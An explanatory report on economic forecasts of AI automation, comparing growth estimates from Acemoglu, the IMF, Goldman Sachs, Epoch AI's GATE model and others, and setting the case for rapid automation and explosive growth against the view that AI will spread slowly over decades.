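# Will AI Automate Much of the Economy? The Case for It and the Chance of Stagnation

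## What the claims say and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which once needed a human mind, such as translating a letter, writing a computer program or reading an X-ray. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most of the attention has gone to large language models. These systems learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and, as "agents", carry out jobs on a computer by themselves. Economists disagree widely about how AI will affect the economy. Published forecasts range from AI adding less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth to world output growing by about 30 percent a year, some ten times the recent rate.

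Much of that distance is real disagreement about AI. Some of it arises because forecasters measure different things, over different periods, under similar names.

### From capability to growth

Every view of AI's economic future includes a position on four steps: AI systems become more capable, firms adopt them, machines take over tasks that people used to do, and output and productivity grow. Many forecasters accept the early steps but doubt the later ones.

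Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A program that fills in tax returns correctly has the capability even if every accountant still works by hand. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular use, including the reorganisation this takes. A clinic that buys software to write up its doctors' notes has begun that process, but the larger change comes when it rearranges its appointments around the time saved. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects is a joint forecast of capability and diffusion. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). To separate the two, they described AI progress by capability alone and told respondents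 that regulation or integration problems could still delay the use of AI.

Economists break jobs down into tasks, or types of work. A paralegal's tasks, for example, include reviewing contracts. Automation means a machine does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means a person uses a machine to do it faster or better. A supermarket's self-service till is automation, and a cashier's barcode scanner is augmentation. The same AI system can be used for both, since a lawyer can review a contract with its help or leave the review to it.

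Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery gets more loaves out of the same ovens and staff by organising the night shift better, its TFP rises. Labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, also rises when the bakery buys another oven. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. If a café has $100 left after paying its suppliers and spends $60 of it on wages, its labour share is 60 percent, which is also the conventional figure for the United States.

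Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's institute, turn the four steps into a multiplication:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI affects × how often people use AI on them × saving per use

In the middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages. Firms use it in 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, and each use lowers the cost by 0.45 log points, or about 36 percent. The calculation is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, so TFP is about 3 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Because the terms are multiplied, even AI that could do every desk job would not raise TFP if nobody used it.

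The formula does not include the split between automation and augmentation, but the split strongly affects how income is divided, because automating a task moves its whole wage bill to the owners of capital, however small the saving. In the paper's extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. The split also affects gross domestic product (GDP), because automated work needs machines. Firms buy more of them, and output rises by more than TFP does. In the scenario where TFP is 3 percent higher, GDP is 8.3 percent higher.

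### Four views

The most far-reaching view is that all four steps happen on a large scale. In this report, substantial automation means that AI and the machines it runs do at least half of the tasks, by wage bill, that people did for pay in 2025. The definition is tied to 2025 tasks because people find new work when machines take over the old. Agriculture employed 43 percent of American workers in 1860 and 1.2 percent in 2015, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President. Machines took over most of the old farm work without causing mass unemployment, so substantial automation does not by itself imply that large numbers of people will be out of work.

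Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, instead groups people by what they expect to happen to jobs. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within roughly a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it removes. An alarmed economist and an excited one could agree that AI will do half of today's tasks and still disagree about how that will affect jobs.

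Other economists expect AI capabilities to advance quickly while growth stays modest. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the economists forecast GDP growth of only 3.5 percent a year, which is high for a rich country today but has precedents after the Second World War. Weak links could produce such a result. A weak link is a task that the final product needs and that improves slowly, so it limits output however cheap the other tasks become. For example, if an architect's drawings take a minute instead of a month, the bricklayers still take as long as before.

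Slow diffusion is the claim that AI capabilities will keep rising but the economy will take decades to absorb them. Tawil's historical example is electricity. Factories had to change their layout to make the most of it, which took more than forty years. The claim is about when AI will affect the economy, so someone who holds it can believe that the eventual effect will be enormous.

In this report, stagnation means that AI capabilities level off near their present state and that AI adds less than about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Both must hold, so stagnation can be no more probable than the less probable of the two. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), includes a scenario in which progress in the leading systems largely halts but firms keep building applications and spreading existing capabilities.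 In that scenario, AI still does in moments a range of tasks that take people hours. The paper's evidence ends in October 2025, so a plateau that began now would start from a higher level. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also treats adoption as a separate uncertainty. Its "Slow Burn" scenario is the nearest to stagnation, but progress there slows rather than stops.

People can doubt that growth will be very fast without expecting stagnation. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts that possibility with the expectation that AI will add under 2 percent to American GDP over ten years. Nearly all past economic growth falls between those two. Ege Erdil, who was the lead author of GATE, the Epoch AI model that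 produces the 30 percent figure, does not personally expect average growth of that size in the United States over the next ten years. Erdil expects it later, which is very different from predicting that AI will fizzle out.

### Compounding, levels and growth rates

Growth compounds, so output can multiply over several years at a lower yearly rate than one might expect. The yearly rate behind a multiple is its nth root minus one, where n is the number of years. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 10^(1/15) − 1, or 16.6 percent a year. At 2 percent, roughly the American rate without AI, output is about 35 percent higher after 15 years. At 30 percent, it is about 51 times as large.

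A new technology can raise the level of output once, or raise the rate at which output grows from then on. Cunningham's compilation of forecasts, described below, quotes a worked example by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work is about 60 percent of the economy, the total gain is 18 percent. With ordinary productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year, output would be about a third higher after 20 years. The one-time gain lifts that to nearly 60 percent. If AI also speeds up invention and adds a percentage point to growth every year, output nearly doubles over the 20 years, and the gap keeps widening after that.

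A one-time gain looks the same as faster growth while it is arriving. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. It expects AI's contribution to annual growth to peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade. Karger and colleagues put the long-run contribution at less than 0.04 points. If a ten-year forecast gives only an average, a reader cannot tell whether it describes a one-time gain or lasting faster growth.

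Confusing the level of GDP with its growth rate produces very large errors. The White House chapter lists estimates of AI's effect on the level of GDP that range from about 1 to 45 percent, most of them over about ten years. The highest works out to 3.8 percent a year. The chapter also cites an older estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that growth would reach 45 percent a year if AI could do every human task. Ten years of that growth would multiply output by about 41.

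The same chapter argues that AI-related investment, which raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, seems to rule out the lowest estimates. That conclusion is premature, because the low estimates are mainly about the hours AI saves. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not its computers ever save anyone time.

### What the published forecasts measure

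*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025 and lists a figure for extra annual growth for each. The lowest, 0.07 percentage points, comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. The figures for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB) and the OECD are mostly below one point. The figure is 1.5 for the bank Goldman Sachs and 2.5 for economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. A scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and Epoch AI's GATE model are both far higher, with GATE the highest. The table shows ten of the fourteen forecasts and what each one measures.

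| Forecast | Points a year | Place | What grows, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US | TFP, over ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | US | Productivity and GDP, to 2035 |
| IMF | 0.2 | Europe | Productivity, over five years |
| ECB | 0.29 | Euro area | TFP, over ten years |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 | US | TFP, over ten years |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 | US, UK and similar economies | Labour productivity, over ten years |
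| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US | Labour productivity, over ten years after wide adoption |
| BIS | 2.5 | US | GDP, over ten years |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 (total growth) | Advanced economies | Output, if full automation comes within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, GATE | 30 (total growth) | World | Output, by 2035 |

The two highest entries, Korinek and Suh's and GATE's, are total growth rates, so they include growth that would have happened anyway. Without that growth, Korinek and Suh's figure would be about two percentage points lower and GATE's about three. Both are also conditional in a way that Acemoglu's is not. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent, for example, assumes that full automation arrives within 20 years. Goldman Sachs's ten-year period starts only once most businesses have adopted AI, so its forecast has no fixed calendar date.

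The choice of measure also changes the lower estimates. Acemoglu's paper gives a TFP gain of at most 0.71 percent over ten years, but the White House chapter reports the paper's estimate of the effect on GDP, which is 0.9 to 1.6 percent. The OECD's 2024 range is 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) plots nine such estimates on one chart by applying them all to American GDP. The chart is easy to read, but some of the estimates were not made for the United States alone, since GATE's rate is for the whole world and a McKinsey figure covers 47 countries.

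The fourteen forecasts are also not all independent. The IMF and ECB economists adapted Acemoglu's method to Europe, and Penn Wharton shares one of Acemoglu's main inputs, the estimate that firms can profitably automate only 23 percent of the tasks AI could affect. The BIS economists assumed a productivity boost of 1.5 points a year, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues, and worked out what it would do to output.

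AI Frontiers identifies three disputes among forecasters: which tasks AI can do, whether institutions will let the economy absorb it, and whether AI can automate invention. According to Karger and colleagues, Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI capabilities will advance. But in Karger and colleagues' own survey, differences in experts' long-run forecasts came more from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about when it would come.

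Several published estimates assume that AI capability stays near its level when they were made. Acemoglu used 2023 ratings of what language models could do, and Goldman Sachs capped AI at the fourth of seven levels of task difficulty and left out robots. In GATE, capability grows with computing power, so its assumptions about capability differ from those of the other estimates, regardless of any disagreement about economics.

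### Where the lines fall

The thresholds for substantial automation and stagnation are round numbers chosen for clarity, and a probability for either outcome also needs a date. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, by 2030 AI performs 30 percent of the economy's tasks by wage bill, 27 percent without a worker, and GDP is growing by 15 percent a year. Most people would call that a transformed economy, yet it falls well short of the threshold of half of all tasks. It would qualify if the threshold were a quarter. Cognitive occupations account for about 62 percent of American employment in the model, so AI without robots would have to do about four-fifths of all cognitive work to reach half of all tasks.

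The stagnation line is just as sensitive. In the same paper's modest scenario, TFP in 2030 is about 0.7 percent higher than without AI, or a little over 0.1 points a year since 2024. GDP is 1.6 percent higher, or nearly 0.3 points a year. The same scenario is therefore below the 0.2 line when measured by TFP and above it when measured by GDP. Among the forecasts in the table, Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's are below the line and the IMF's is on it. Moving the line down to 0.1 would leave only Acemoglu's below it, and moving it up to 0.3 would put the IMF's and the ECB's below it as well. A low figure alone does not meet the definition, since stagnation also requires that capabilities stop rising. But moving the line still changes how many futures count as stagnation, and so changes its probability, without any new fact about AI.

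## The case that AI will automate much of the economy

The case for substantial automation does not depend on any forecast of growth. It starts from what machines can do and what employers will pay for. As its supporters put it, there are six premises:

1. No known task is beyond machines in principle.
2. AI capabilities are rising on many fronts.
3. Firms can copy an AI worker, which they cannot do with a person.
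4. The cost of an AI worker is falling.
5. Firms will pay for labour that does the same job for less.
6. AI can help firms to adopt AI.

If all six premises hold and nothing intervenes, machines will eventually do most of the tasks that people did for pay in 2025, though the premises don't imply a particular date.

The argument that no task is beyond machines rests on the example of the human brain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that the brain does human work on the energy and data one person uses, so nothing in physics requires a machine to need more. The exceptions are tasks people value because a person does them. For example, people still pay to watch human chess tournaments even though computers beat every human player.

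The other premises are empirical, though the premise that AI can be copied is close to a plain fact about software. A hospital cannot copy an outstanding radiologist, but a developer that has trained an outstanding AI radiologist can run as many copies as its computers can support and spread the cost of training over all of them.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on tasks from real jobs. Models succeeded at about 60 percent of text-based tasks that take a person an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and at more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. The gains were broad, and if they continue, models will complete most text-based tasks with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030. Success here means work of minimally sufficient quality, which is a low bar for some jobs. For example,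 if one in ten contract reviews is wrong, a lawyer still has to check them to find the wrong one.

The evidence on cost is more mixed than supporters usually acknowledge. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result in image recognition every 9 to 16 months. But the newest tasks are the most expensive. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, notes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the work of a research agent. It is therefore safer to assume that AI will be cheap for work it already does well than for work it has yet to learn.

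Employers have a strong reason to buy AI that can do their workers' jobs, because they pay workers about $50 trillion a year worldwide, according to Potlogea and Ho. Yafah Edelman, a researcher at the non-profit institute Epoch AI, argued in a 2025 podcast by the institute that competition will overcome any reluctance to use AI, because a rival will offer what looks like the same service for much less. Jaime Sevilla, the institute's director, expected many customers to keep wanting a person to check the work.

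Sevilla and Edelman also argue that AI can speed up its own adoption. A firm that lacks the software to connect an AI system to its work can ask the system to write it. OpenAI could have ChatGPT review each user's past requests and tell them when one that used to fail has become possible. These ideas help with technical obstacles and with people not knowing what AI can do, but they help less with organizational changes, such as a clinic rearranging its appointments. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* warns that adoption could take substantially longer than the gains in capability.

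All six premises could be true while the economy grew at an ordinary pace, as it did while machines took over farm work. Most of them support only the case for automation. The premises about copying and low cost, taken together, also support the argument for explosive growth, because they mean that the number of people no longer limits the size of the workforce.

### When firms can build their workers

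For most of history a richer society could feed more people, and more people had more ideas, which made the society richer again. Davidson uses this loop to explain why growth in world output sped up over 10,000 years. The rate first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Output per head in the leading economies has since grown by about 2 percent a year without speeding up. AI that could do both production and research would restore the loop, with AI systems in place of extra people.

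The historical argument has weak points. Economists disagree about how far to trust output figures for ancient times. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve to these figures that implies infinite output by 2047, so growth cannot follow it for long even if it describes the past well. In the survey of long-run growth that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. However, the survey did not mention advanced AI and gave no figures from before 1900. Davidson concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain. The same theory also makes it plausible that growth will slow as populations stop growing and ideas get harder to find.

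A much simpler calculation shows why it matters whether firms can build their workers. Suppose that machines do every task, so that output depends only on the stock of machines, K. Each dollar of machinery produces A dollars of output a year, which makes total output Y = AK. People save a share s of that output and spend it on new machines, while a share d of the old machines wears out each year. The stock then changes by

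dK/dt = sY − dK = (sA − d)K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of the stock. Because A is constant, output grows at the same rate:

g = sA − d

With a savings rate of 0.3 and depreciation of 0.1, A = 0.5 gives growth of 0.15 − 0.10, or 5 percent a year, and A = 1.5 gives 0.45 − 0.10, or 35 percent. The economy can grow at either rate without new ideas. The formula does not describe today's economy, because production still requires people as well as machines. A taxi firm that doubles its cars but not its drivers carries few extra passengers. If the cars were driverless, the firm could keep growing as long as it could buy more of them and find passengers.

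The result depends heavily on A. Erdil and Besiroglu put American output in 2019 at about $20 trillion and the capital stock at about $70 trillion, so A, which is output divided by capital, was about 0.29. With that value and the same savings and depreciation, the formula gives growth of −1.4 percent. A would have to rise almost fivefold for growth to reach 30 percent.

### Three routes to explosive growth

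Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways AI that substitutes for workers could produce growth of 30 percent a year. One is that the number of digital workers could grow very fast. They take the human brain to do about 10^15 operations a second, a figure from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. That much computing power cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. An American worker produces over $100,000 of output a year, so a $15,000 substitute would quickly pay for itself. Once the economy had invested in the best mix of AI workers and other capital, A would be about 1.5 by their figures, the higher of the two values in the example above.

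That estimate could be far off. If the brain does ten times as many operations, which is within Carlsmith's range, an AI worker would cost $150,000, A would fall to about 0.3 and the growth would disappear. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices, though they expect chips to become much cheaper. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies, though they note that an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. Adding that to the original price of every AI worker would cut A to about 0.36, and growth in the example from 35 percent to about 1 percent. Many jobs need no robot, and robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them, but the calculation is much stronger for office work than for the whole economy.

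Delays in building would also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu show that an investment lag of a couple of years reduces growth to roughly 60 percent of what it would otherwise be, though they consider this effect small compared with the other uncertainties. In the example, such a lag would lower growth from 35 to about 21 percent, which is still faster than any large economy has ever grown but below the threshold for explosive growth.

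Another difficulty is that a larger workforce might only make more of the same goods. If the world's population doubled, output might double too, but nobody would be richer. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without new technology.

New ideas could also lead to explosive growth. Every firm can use a better chip design at the same time, whereas only one firm can use a given machine. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that in the United States, doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 percent. If doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, then doubling research as well eventually multiplies output by about 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Because output grows more than inputs, there is more to invest in the next round, and the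 growth rate keeps rising.

Growth can accelerate even if doubling the workers and machines less than doubles output. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that firms can build rise by 1 percent, and let r be the percentage by which technology rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if β + r is more than 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think it probably is, and call the argument moderately strong. They give some weight to rival theories in which institutions, such as secure property rights, matter more for growth than the number of researchers.

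The last route is a one-time gain from automation that arrives quickly. Its size depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, scarce tasks hold back total output. Suppose AI provides practically unlimited labour for most tasks and people move to the share f that remains. Output then rises by a factor of

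(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

If a tenth of tasks remain and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Spread over 17 years, that is more than 30 percent a year. If half of all tasks remain, the threshold for substantial automation, output rises fourfold. That is 32 percent a year if it takes five years, but less than 5 percent a year if it takes thirty. The same amount of automation can produce either explosive or ordinary growth, depending on how long it takes.

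Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of their three arguments. It assumes unlimited AI labour, which is generous, because they estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers. There is also no good evidence on how many tasks would remain.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models these effects together in three parts. The first turns investment in chips and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The second turns effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of digital labour available for each. The third calculates output from AI, human labour and other capital. Some of that output then goes back into AI, and the cycle repeats.

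In Potlogea and Ho's default simulations, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it has automated about 50 to 70 percent. They then added three features that slow growth: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers who cannot move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year when 40 percent of tasks were automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

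The formula for a one-time gain helps to explain why automating less than a third of tasks could have such a large effect. With σ at about 0.6, GATE's default, unlimited labour on 30 percent of tasks multiplies output by about 2.5. Growth then averages 20 percent a year if the change takes five years, 9.5 percent if it takes ten, and 4.6 percent if it takes twenty. Sevilla similarly estimated in the podcast that automating the roughly 30 percent of American working time that people could spend remotely would give growth of perhaps 10 percent a year if it took a decade.

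GATE produces such high growth rates mainly because it automates tasks quickly. Enough computing power can automate any task, and the model has no explicit delay while firms adopt the technology. It also treats manual tasks like any others, without modelling robots. A single planner decides how much to invest for everyone's benefit and, in the default version, knows what AI will be able to do. For 2025 the planner chose to invest $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The largest real commitment that Potlogea and Ho mention, the Stargate data-centre project, was $500 billion. Other omissions lower GATE's growth rates, such as leaving out all technical progress unrelated to AI.

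Potlogea and Ho think the investment gap may partly mean that the world is spending too little on AI, though they say they cannot fully explain it. Edelman considers the investment model GATE's biggest flaw, arguing that real investors commit some multiple of what AI already earns, perhaps ten times, and that each further tenfold expansion of the infrastructure takes a year longer to build than the one before. In GATE's default simulation, the world economy also grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. GATE is therefore useful for estimating how fast the economy would grow if automation came quickly, but it is of little use for predicting whether it will.

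### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI that could do most work might still not cause explosive growth. They estimate how likely each reason is to be enough to prevent such growth. In their estimates, "unlikely" means 10 to 33 percent and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 percent.

One objection is that people might keep a share of the work if governments restrict the training of large AI systems or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be enormous and the restrictions would have to last for decades across most of the world. They compare such restrictions to England's bans on skilled workers and machinery leaving the country, which smugglers defeated from the 1780s onwards and the government had abandoned by the 1840s. The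 comparison is better evidence about the whole world than about a single country, where rules could hold back automation for a long time.

Problems with alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, could also keep humans in charge of important decisions. If a quarter of tasks stayed with people and σ were as low as a third, the one-time gain would be eightfold, and it would have to arrive within about eight years to count as explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also rate this objection unlikely to succeed, though they admit that it makes a large human share more believable. They consider the objection that customers will insist on human service very unlikely to succeed. They guess that people would insist on it for 5 to 10 percent of tasks, which with a σ of 0.7 would still allow output to grow at least a thousandfold.

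Land, energy and machinery could also run short. Buildings cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and people use roughly a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the planet. Output could grow by a factor of 50 or more before land became an absolute limit, even without more efficient use. Building machines fast enough would be harder. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached 15 percent in single years, so explosive growth would require twice the fastest pace on record. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that such shortages are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and that fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to do so.

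Automation could also be slow if the hardest tasks need vastly more computing power than the easiest. Erdil and Besiroglu again judge this objection unlikely to succeed. They think the change from the first noticeable economic effects to full automation would take 30 to 40 years at most. They add that the last tasks are the most valuable, because automating them removes the final bottlenecks, so even a steady pace of automation would end in a burst of growth. Their example of growth too slow to be explosive is a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years. That is still 12 percent a year, so the economy could grow far faster than normal even if an objection to explosive growth is correct.

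They think it very unlikely that research will be too hard for growth to speed up, since the number of AI workers can grow fast without new technology. They are not persuaded by the argument that AI won't speed up growth because electricity and computers didn't, since neither could replace workers in general. They also think it unlikely that statisticians would miss explosive growth. Counting free online content, for example, would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

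Together, these verdicts leave more doubt about explosive growth than any one of them does alone. Five of the objections are rated "unlikely" to succeed and four "very unlikely". If the objections were independent, the chance of all nine failing would be between 9 and 57 percent, depending on where the true probabilities fall within the range each label covers. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are linked, because AI powerful enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others, which makes it more likely that all nine fail. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all tasks, and that a probability below 20 percent would be unreasonably low. These are two researchers' judgements about an economy unlike any that growth models have described. The objections also take capable AI as given, so they do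 not cover the possibility that it is never developed.

### Who expects this, and when

The best-known predictions come from people who run AI companies, and they are mostly about what AI will be able to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects human-level AI within a few years. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has said for more than a decade that there is a 50% chance of it by 2028. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

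All four have a commercial interest in these predictions. Amodei, Hassabis and Legg work for companies that sell AI, and Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that bets on it. Investors and customers are more likely to pay for AI if they believe it will soon do most work. But people inside AI companies also see new systems before anyone else. Even if they are right about what AI will be able to do, their forecasts do not show how soon firms would give it the work.

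*One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Korinek now leads research at Anthropic, so he too has a commercial interest, but that does not explain why so many others share his concern. In July 2026, he helped to organise a statement by more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates. According to IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'*, the signatories warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They treated this as a serious possibility but gave no probability or growth rate.

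In 2025, Sevilla thought AI that could do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a person was most likely to arrive in 2034. Edelman's most likely date was 2035, with a 90 percent range from 2027 to the late 2040s. Sevilla thought this AI could bring several years of growth at about 10 percent, and that much faster growth would require large numbers of robots. Edelman was less sure that the need for robots would be such an obstacle.

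Ege Erdil has also argued that AI will automate much of the economy, but more slowly. In April 2025 Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, with a 30 percent chance that it would happen within ten. Employers worldwide pay roughly $20 trillion a year for work that can be done remotely, so Erdil took that as the revenue AI would earn once it had automated this work. If the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia kept growing at its long-run percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, so its percentage growth was slowing. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but its growth slowed about tenfold after the dotcom boom.

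Erdil reached a similar date by calculating how much computing power AI would have. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips together had about as much computing power as four million human brains. After 20 more years of falling prices, and with spending of $10 trillion a year, AI would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. Erdil saw no good reason to expect AI to take over most work long before it had computing power on that scale. The most common argument for an earlier date is that AI will first automate AI research and then improve very quickly. Erdil put the chance of such rapid improvement within a decade at only about 10 percent, because research also needs experiments and data. In Erdil's view, explosive growth would come after AI had already spread through much of the economy.

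In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast the same month, Erdil's estimate was longer, about 30 years, because he was talking about AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker does. Besiroglu's estimate differed by about five years. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, published in May 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote that AI models still fell far short of doing a software engineer's whole job and that engineers had to supervise them closely.

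Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett also have a commercial interest. Fortune reported that they started a company, Mechanize, in 2025. In its launch statement, quoted in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, the company said it would produce training data and simulated workplaces to enable "the full automation of the economy". They started it two years after the first version of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, so the company cannot have motivated the original argument. The founders also disagree about when automation will come. In an Epoch AI conversation from March 2025, Barnett described himself and Erdil as the institute's two extremes, with Barnett expecting fast progress and Erdil expecting slow progress.

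It is unclear whether Erdil still expects automation to take so long. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasts by Erdil, Besiroglu, Amodei, Hassabis and others. Most of the forecasters who changed their estimates during 2025 moved them later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their estimate moved it earlier, but FutureSearch does not say whether Erdil was among them.

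## The case that AI will spread slowly, over decades

Erdil expects automation to take decades because AI will need far more computing power than it has now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would expect it to take decades even if that computing power were already available. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a capable AI system changes the economy only after someone has built it into useful products and people have reorganised their work around them. They argue that these steps move at different speeds and that the later ones are slow.

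Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect the eventual change to be very large. They accept that machines might one day do every task people do now, but think people would then move on to new tasks. One critic, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, objects that the name hardly fits a future Narayanan has described, in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI.

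Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to stop improving either. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some of them took it as support for the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it was not, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Rapid advances would, however, contradict a forecast of stagnation. A new record on a test is therefore no evidence against their view. Better evidence would be firms reorganising within a few years, or AI quickly taking up a large share of working hours. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

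In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Unreliable results, unfinished details |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, safety |
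| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs |

Safety requirements slow the spread of AI where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, as in drug testing. Even in less dangerous work, such as customer service, errors are serious enough to limit how freely a system can learn on the job.

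In medicine, a high adoption figure can obscure how cautiously doctors use AI. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but that includes software that transcribes their dictated notes. About 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices discourage doctors from handing decisions to AI.

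### What test scores leave out

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards remembering legal facts, which language models are good at. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to test, since each has a right answer. Automating the drafting of court filings would change the profession far more, but drafting is much harder to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy. People who judge AI by the tests it passes will therefore tend to overestimate its usefulness.

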